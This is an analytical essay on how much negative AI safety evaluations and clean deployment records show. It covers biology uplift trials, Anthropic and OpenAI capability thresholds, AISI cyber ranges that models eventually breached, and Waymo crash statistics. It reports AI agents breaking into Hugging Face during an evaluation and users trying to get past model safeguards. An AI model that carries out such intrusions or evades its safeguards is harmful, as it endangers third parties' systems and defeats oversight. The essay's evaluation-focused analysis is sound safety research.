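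OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out six days after RAND publicised its study. It covered 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people at student level. Half of each group used the internet alone, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Everyone did five written research tasks, which specialists scored out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. OpenAI gave no confidence intervals for these averages in its text. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift" that was not statistically significant.

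The result was not significant because OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction for its many comparisons. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, with no correction. The test was one-sided, so the bottom of a 90% confidence interval for that difference must have been above zero. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction because, without it, the study would have counted as evidence that GPT-4 could help someone plan misuse.

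The correction made it much harder for such a small study to detect an effect. Suppose GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a substantial effect. With 25 experts in each arm, a single test would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups, that chance fell to about 25%.

Because OpenAI began by assuming that GPT-4 gave no help, the correction made help harder to find. If it had begun by assuming that the model was dangerous, the same correction would have made the model harder to clear. OpenAI had a reason to use it, because 50 uncorrected tests would produce two or three false alarms on average. But singling out total accuracy after seeing the results would also have been unfair. Naming one main outcome before the study begins avoids both problems. OpenAI itself warned that standard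 methods guard against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger could do far more harm.

Other features of the study also made help harder to detect. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later correct steps in that part of the task. The students used the public version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards, whereas the experts had a version that did not refuse. The experts' larger gain may therefore be due to the version they used rather than their training. The news summary *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search* nevertheless reported that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk".

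### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In both of these studies, people only wrote plans and answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had people work in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the techniques involved. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests. Both groups had already received four hours of training in using language models.

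The volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose supplies from a list that included many they did not need. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. None of the tasks was dangerous, but together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was whether a person completed all three central tasks (growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus). The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

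Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

Most of the other results favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025), which is significant on its own but not after a Bonferroni correction for four tasks. AI users also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers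 split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because there were few successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it agrees with the step-by-step figures, and a modest benefit summarizes the trial better than no benefit.

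### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues sized the trial by assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the three central tasks. A separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three, and with so few successes, chance can easily hide a real effect.

The researchers used the internet group's actual completion rate, 6.6%, to calculate the trial's chance of getting a statistically significant result. The chance was 36% if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and 73% if AI tripled the odds, which would raise it to about 17%.

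A non-significant result therefore reduces the odds that AI has such a doubling effect by only about a third. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, are somewhat stronger evidence and reduce the odds by about 60% instead of a third. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect equally likely would still give a doubling a probability of about 30%.

The trial was also limited to beginners, who worked alone for about 150 hours in a laboratory. They did not have to obtain materials, equip the laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. No trained biologists or teams took part, so the trial can't show how much AI would help them, just as data from late pregnancy could not show what thalidomide did to an embryo's limbs.

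The volunteers may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. More practice might have helped, although those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

The trial used models from mid-2025, starting with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 and ending with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They also mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors of the kind that held their volunteers back.

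### Hands, materials and quiz scores

Sceptics argue that amateurs lack laboratory skill and materials more than they lack knowledge, so a better source of knowledge changes little. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's analogy that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. They also point to a database of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. Those 36 killed an average of one person for every four attacks. OpenAI found that detailed information on dangerous organisms was already easier to get online than it had expected. It reasoned that, since bioterrorism is still rare, something other than a lack of information is probably stopping people.

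The laboratory trial supports much of this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because video shows how to hold and move things in a way that text cannot. Between the second week and the last, people using AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials for DNA work. AI users ordered their first supplies sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones.

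Models of that generation had already beaten experts on written biology tests, so the trial is also evidence that quiz-style tests can overstate the danger from novices. Specialists write the questions in technical language and already know what to ask. As Hong and colleagues note, a beginner may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. Trained users should have less of this difficulty, so the same quiz score could indicate much more danger from a microbiologist than from a novice.

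Some of the trial's results count against the sceptics. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Five people with no AI and almost no experience completed all three central tasks in eight weeks of half-days. Lack of hands-on skill is clearly a barrier, but a determined beginner can sometimes get past it, and it is lower for anyone with training.

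RAND has also published the opposite view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They argued from examples, which can show that a model offers useful guidance but not how often people who follow it would succeed. A controlled trial, even one as imprecise as that of Hong and colleagues, is better evidence of how often they would.

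### From "no evidence of uplift" to "cannot rule it out"

In May 2025, a month before the trial's volunteers started work, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. According to a summary of the system card, Anthropic had been unable to rule out that the model would give the kind of help those safeguards were meant to prevent. According to a news report reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the safeguards were for models that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic technical education to obtain or make biological weapons. In the same report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices.

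OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and use software on its own. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which its rules required stronger safeguards. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Eighteen months earlier, the company had presented a lack of conclusive evidence as a mildly reassuring result.

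The models had improved in the meantime, but the companies had also changed what they needed to show. In the later trial, the interval for the effect of AI ran from 0.24 to 2.62. It includes 1, so there is no significant evidence that AI helped, but it also includes 2, so the result is consistent with AI doubling a novice's chances. Given this result, a company that required proof of help before adding safeguards would have added none, while one that required proof that any help was small before removing them would have kept them.

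The stricter rule requires a limit on how much help is acceptable. The trial would be enough to clear the mid-2025 models for beginners like these if the limit were a threefold increase in success, because the top of the interval is below 3, but not if it were a twofold increase. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous, and the trial did not address that question.

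Meeting a strict limit would also require a much larger trial. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group completed the tasks, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the completion rate.

A developer that adds safeguards after every inconclusive test will therefore add some to models that don't need them, and these will hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had stopped too much harmless work. It kept its blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for a weapon. The change suggests that the original safeguards were far too broad, but it isn't evidence that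 the model was safe without any.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

By late 2026 Anthropic no longer relied on the inability argument at CB-1, its lower threshold, which covers known weapons. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought that model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. According to the same notes, the company's safety policy of February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on judging overall risk. In July Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it did the same with Claude Opus 5.5.

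The laboratory trial is consistent with these decisions. Its volunteers used much older models, and its results did not rule out a substantial benefit even from those.

Anthropic still argues that its models lack the dangerous capabilities covered by its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while the public gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards. If the judgement is wrong, a member of the public trying to misuse Fable would still have to get past those safeguards, and the greater danger would come from someone who gained access to Mythos.

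Evidence about CB-2 is harder to collect than evidence about novices because few people could play the team in the scenario. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic relied heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, and Mythos 5.1 had already done well on it.

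Human trials take longer than the release schedule allows. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on November 9. The trial with 153 novices took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared six months after that. If a similar trial began on the day a model was released, its results would appear after the model's successor was in use, and using them to judge the successor would mean relying on a test of the earlier model.

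Anthropic has also updated its policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold as it learns more, but "below CB-2" may then mean something different for a model tested in June than for one tested in November.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 largely because it rarely came up with new ideas. If models gain that ability gradually, expert ratings should rise from one release to the next and give some warning. But reassuring ratings of earlier models would give no warning of a sudden gain, which the experts would have to notice in the few weeks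 they have with the new model.

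## Computer intrusion: failed tests and how quickly they went out of date

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time testers had it try to break into a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, broke into the same network on all 12 attempts. The first result may have been accurate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but within four months it was out of date as a guide to what AI could do.

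The tester was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before and after release. AISI has also found that a model can fail a test and then pass it with a larger budget.

### Why failure on a cyber range seemed to show a limit

Many tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. A real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many computers. To test this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to plan an attack, carry it out and recover when something fails. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates they would take a person 20 hours.

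AISI's early ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. They contained a weak route for models to find, and models started inside the network, which nobody was defending. Models were not penalized for setting off alerts. These features made success harder to interpret but made failure informative, because a model that cannot get through an undefended network will probably not get through a defended one.

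A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the lack of that skill caused the failure. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not complete Cooling Tower, a range about attacking the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that a model may fail these tests either because it lacks hacking skills or because it cannot keep to a plan through a long attack. Better software around the model might fix the second problem without changing the model.

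### The results from April to December 2026

The table lists what AISI reported for three ranges. A success means that the model completed the whole attack. The budgets are in tokens.

| Reported | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No successes; 10 runs each, up to 10 million tokens |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | No successes; 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, 5 up to 100 million |
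| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | No successes; 10 runs each, up to 100 million tokens |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 successes in 10 runs, up to 100 million tokens |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | No successes |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 successes in 10 runs |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 successes in 10 runs |
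| Later in 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 successes in 10 runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 successes in 11 completed runs; median cost $429 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 successes in 12 runs; median cost $168 |

The early failures were weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were limited to 10 million, so their 20 runs provide almost no evidence about what they could have done with more. Claude Opus 4.5 had only five runs with a large enough budget, and a model that succeeds three times in ten, as Mythos Preview did, has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row.

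Counting completed steps was more informative than counting successes because it showed models getting closer to finishing The Last Ones before any of them did. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22.

AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps to make Zero Energy much harder, and took five months to build it. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. The range follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete the attack and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both models formed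 and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at 78%, by the same arithmetic that bounds a failure rate after a clean record. But this rate applies only under the conditions of the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the models would do in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an attack and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They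 had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test therefore mostly measured how well they could move through a network, and provides much less evidence about whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

### Overturned and out-of-date results

A negative result is overturned when the same model later proves capable, and goes out of date when a new model can do what the old one could not. If a developer releases a model because it failed a test and that result is later overturned, the developer has unknowingly released a dangerous model. If the result only goes out of date, the release decision may still have been right, but the new model needs its own decision.

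AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, looked for results of the first kind by giving models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the smaller budget, testers would have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks. Even with the larger budget, the average run cost about $10 and none cost as much as $60.

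The token budget also greatly affects a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI found that one recent model's horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Similarly, if AISI had stopped its Mythos Preview runs at 10 million tokens in April, it would have reported that no model could complete The Last Ones.

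None of these cases involved a developer retracting a published safety judgement, but they show how easily a test can miss an ability. A failure at a fixed budget supports only the claim that the model cannot do the task for that amount of money. Irregular proposes measuring the price directly:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

At low budgets this figure is very high because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. Testers who find the lowest point know roughly what the task would cost an attacker, which is more useful than a success rate at an arbitrary budget limit.

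Small computing budgets used to be reasonable because older models tended to lose track of what they were doing, so longer runs mostly used more computing without succeeding more often. According to AISI, this began to change with models released around November 2025. Tests with small budgets had measured earlier models fairly well, but they began to underestimate new ones. Larger budgets do not help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can when it tries to break into a computer.

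Some cases fall between the two kinds. After April, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six runs out of ten, up from three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 37% of the time, so the newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower, which the old one never finished, are better evidence of a real improvement. These successes did not overturn the April result, because AISI had tested the older version then. Boeing's analysis of MCAS similarly described a weaker version than the one that flew. A negative result is only useful if evaluators specify which version of a model it covers.

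When a new model passes a test, testers can check whether the ability is new by giving an older model the same test. AISI ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy range, and it failed, which makes it unlikely that the Astra models succeeded only because the range was easy. But Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Such comparisons can also show that an ability is not new. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

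### How long a negative result lasts

AISI's estimates of the time horizon give a rough idea of how quickly a hard test becomes an easy one. If the horizon doubles every T months, a task k times as long as today's horizon comes within reach after

t = T × log₂ k months.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Suppose testers start designing a range around a task four times as long as models can manage. Models will be able to complete it in 16 months if the length doubles every 8 months, but in only 9.4 if it doubles every 4.7. If the range takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, the faster rate leaves about four months in which it is useful after it opens.

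Even that may be too generous. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon's estimated doubling time shrank in proportion, from 4.7 months to about 2.9, the range would be out of date less than a month after it opened.

These figures are only illustrative. AISI warns that its curve is an imperfect model and not a forecast. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and it has timed few people on them. The newest models complete nearly all of those tasks, so the tests can no longer measure the limits of these models' abilities.

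Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, although AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's failure and the Astra models' success on the same day.

A finding that only a few closely guarded models have an ability can also go out of date once companies release equally capable models whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder reports that such open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, and that AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate the open models. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around June 2027. People who run an open model can remove its safeguards, so AISI's tests with safeguards disabled would then be a fair guide to what the public could do.

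Developers can attach a warning to a negative result, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its safety framework sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, low enough that if a model stays under the threshold, no model is likely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges in a new set of hacking tests and 1 of 13 in an older set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, at which it could cut the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more. But the model had passed the alert threshold, and the company wrote that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. It planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

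This was much more useful than "not reached" alone, because readers could see how soon the finding might go out of date. But an alert threshold gives warning only if some model falls between it and the critical level. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from failing every run to succeeding in every completed run, with no tested model in between.

### What "Critical" means in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI rates its models' hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. "Critical" is the top rating. According to OpenAI, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

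- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier models "High", one level below "Critical". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out "Critical" because preliminary test results were so strong. In the GPT-6.2 system card, dated November 17, it said the models met the "Critical" threshold. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Those results are relevant mainly to the second criterion, because Zero Energy was a simulation and a single network cannot represent "many" real systems.

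Another tester's report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model could endanger real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding and AISI's can both be true, because Irregular's targets may have been better protected and AISI's setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, anyone who inferred from Irregular's result that GPT-6 Astra would fail against any well-defended network would have been wrong about Zero Energy.

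Because its model is rated "Critical", OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is unable to do the harm, so it has to rely on safeguards. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with high-risk hacking, and offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still did not refuse about one in twelve.

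### Do undefended ranges exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics argue that success on a cyber range is weak evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI to test clients' defences, as saying that the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* expresses more concern about the technology but makes a related criticism, that evaluations should include active defenders.

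Irregular's figures support the sceptics. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, where Sol had scored 51%. Evading detection matters most against a live security team, which AISI's range did not have.

This is a good reason not to treat GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes as a forecast of 12 successful attacks on real companies. But it doesn't make the earlier failures reassuring again. Those failures suggested safety because the ranges were easy, and models have now passed both the easy ranges and a harder one. A developer who believes that live defenders would stop the model needs a test with live defenders. The sceptics' point also offers little reassurance to an organisation with no security team. AI agents have already attacked a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing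 platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, although OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

Epoch AI describes another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and yet its release caused no catastrophe. This argument itself relies on a clean record, which covered only the few months GPT-5.5 had been in use.

A stronger defence of the ranges is that AISI used them to test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and found the new ability immediately. The 2026 results were a success for detection but less successful as a forecast, since AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult and had no earlier result on it to suggest otherwise.

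So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It intends to test other companies' models too, but until it does, their lack of a successful attack is no evidence that they would fail.

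## Widespread use of AI without a catastrophe

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before OpenAI released it. No tester can match the scale of use after release, since more than a billion people now use AI. Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe, such as an epidemic or a power grid collapse, to that use, and many people conclude that the danger was overstated.

### The case from wide use

In August 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He argued that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that models were developing different strengths. He was disputing a forecast that the leading model would improve itself so quickly that it left every rival behind. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the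 feared uncontrollable superintelligence had not emerged.

This argument is better than pointing to the lack of a disaster, because it compares a forecast with observations that could have turned out differently. But it counts mainly against the forecast of a sudden take-off by one company, since a terrorist could misuse a model even if five companies had equally good ones.

Other sceptics point to warnings about particular models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, recalls in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people called publicly downloadable models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023. "Both of these waves came and went," he writes. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* also compares the alarm over Anthropic's model with that over GPT-2. The blog New Savanna (2026) reports that Yann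 LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told an interviewer he had never believed it was a mistake to put AI in everyone's hands.

A billion users must include some who would cause a disaster if a chatbot made it easy, and they have had years to try. Anyone can also run GPT-2 and many later open models without safeguards. It is reasonable to argue that if those models had made a catastrophe easy, somebody would probably have caused one by now.

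For the older open models, the argument seems right. Lambert is more careful about newer ones. He calls the danger to computer systems from a model like Mythos "far more tangible" than the risks people discussed with GPT-4. He also notes that people can already use open image generators to make sexual deepfakes of real people, which was one of the things people worried about.

The failed warnings were also milder than people tend to remember. OpenAI held back GPT-2 mainly because it might help people produce misinformation, not because it might kill anyone. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that false alarms can be worth accepting. If a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack, provided the villagers still respond to the hundredth alarm.

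Many warnings concerned systems that nobody had built yet, so the clean record is strong evidence only against forecasts of an early disaster. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, another of the 2018 Turing Award winners, expected AI to become smarter than people within five to 20 years, which could mean as late as 2043. Suppose someone gave AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2043, and thought that if one came, there was only a 5% chance of its coming before 2027. The clean record so far should lower their 10% to about 9.5%. If they had instead thought there was a 50% chance of its coming before 2027, the record should lower their 10% to about 5%.

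### Few users put the danger to the test

Most people who use AI want help with emails, homework or code. Their requests provide no more evidence about engineered epidemics than men taking thalidomide provided about birth defects. Suppose one user in ten million has seriously tried to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A billion users would then include 100 who had tried. If all 100 failed, the upper bound on their success rate would be 3% by the rule of three, which is very high for an attempt to start an epidemic. The real number of attempts is unknown, and some may still be under way.

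Most of these users also have models with safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI give the more permissive versions of their best models only to customers they have approved. The public record is therefore evidence about models with safeguards and can't show what would happen without them, just as biologists' early experiments behind containment could not show what escaped bacteria would do. Marcus complains that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" to a model it had called too dangerous and then sold it to anyone. That looks inconsistent if the guardrails are weak, but if they work, the release doesn't show that the original warning was false.

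The models also keep changing. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, so much of the cited record belongs to weaker systems. Models that a company uses only internally have no public record. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most to drive the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Who would notice an AI incident

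Only the company that runs a closed model can see most of what people do with it. If someone uses the model in a cyberattack, the company can suspend the account or call the police, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that neither option exists for open models. People can also modify an open model in ways that are hard to trace, so investigators may never learn that it was used in an attack.

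Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports and public submissions. They help show what kinds of things go wrong, but they mostly miss incidents that companies keep to themselves, and their totals can rise because journalists have become more interested in AI. They also don't count how often people used the systems without trouble, so nobody can turn the totals into a failure rate.

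A legal duty to report incidents helps only if the company knows about them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not gone public first.

After that attack, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Most AI users would have had no way of knowing about these incidents, so not having heard of any problems is weak evidence that there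 have been none.

### What Waymo can show with 271 million miles

The record of Waymo's driverless taxis is much better evidence, because the company counts miles as well as crashes. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The table shows approximate crash counts, calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

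| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crashes are also likely to be detected, because American regulators require companies like it to report even minor contact that causes damage. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo allows for this by raising the human rate for crashes causing any injury, but it does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse by comparison on those measures.

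Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it a lot. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is 85% below the 58 expected of human drivers, if the human figure is right. Waymo's cars have clearly driven enough miles to settle whether they have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on these roads.

It isn't enough to settle whether they cause fewer deaths. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and deaths are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car maker would need

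3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. But an average American driver would cause only about three deaths over the same distance, and a record with even one death would fail the test. If Waymo's true rate were half the national rate, it would typically need about 1.1 billion miles, with around six deaths, before the upper bound on its rate fell below the national rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

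An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety broadly supports Waymo. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. A single total of 50 million miles would have hidden this. Waymo's own longer record shows 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but it counts injuries rather than police-reportable crashes.

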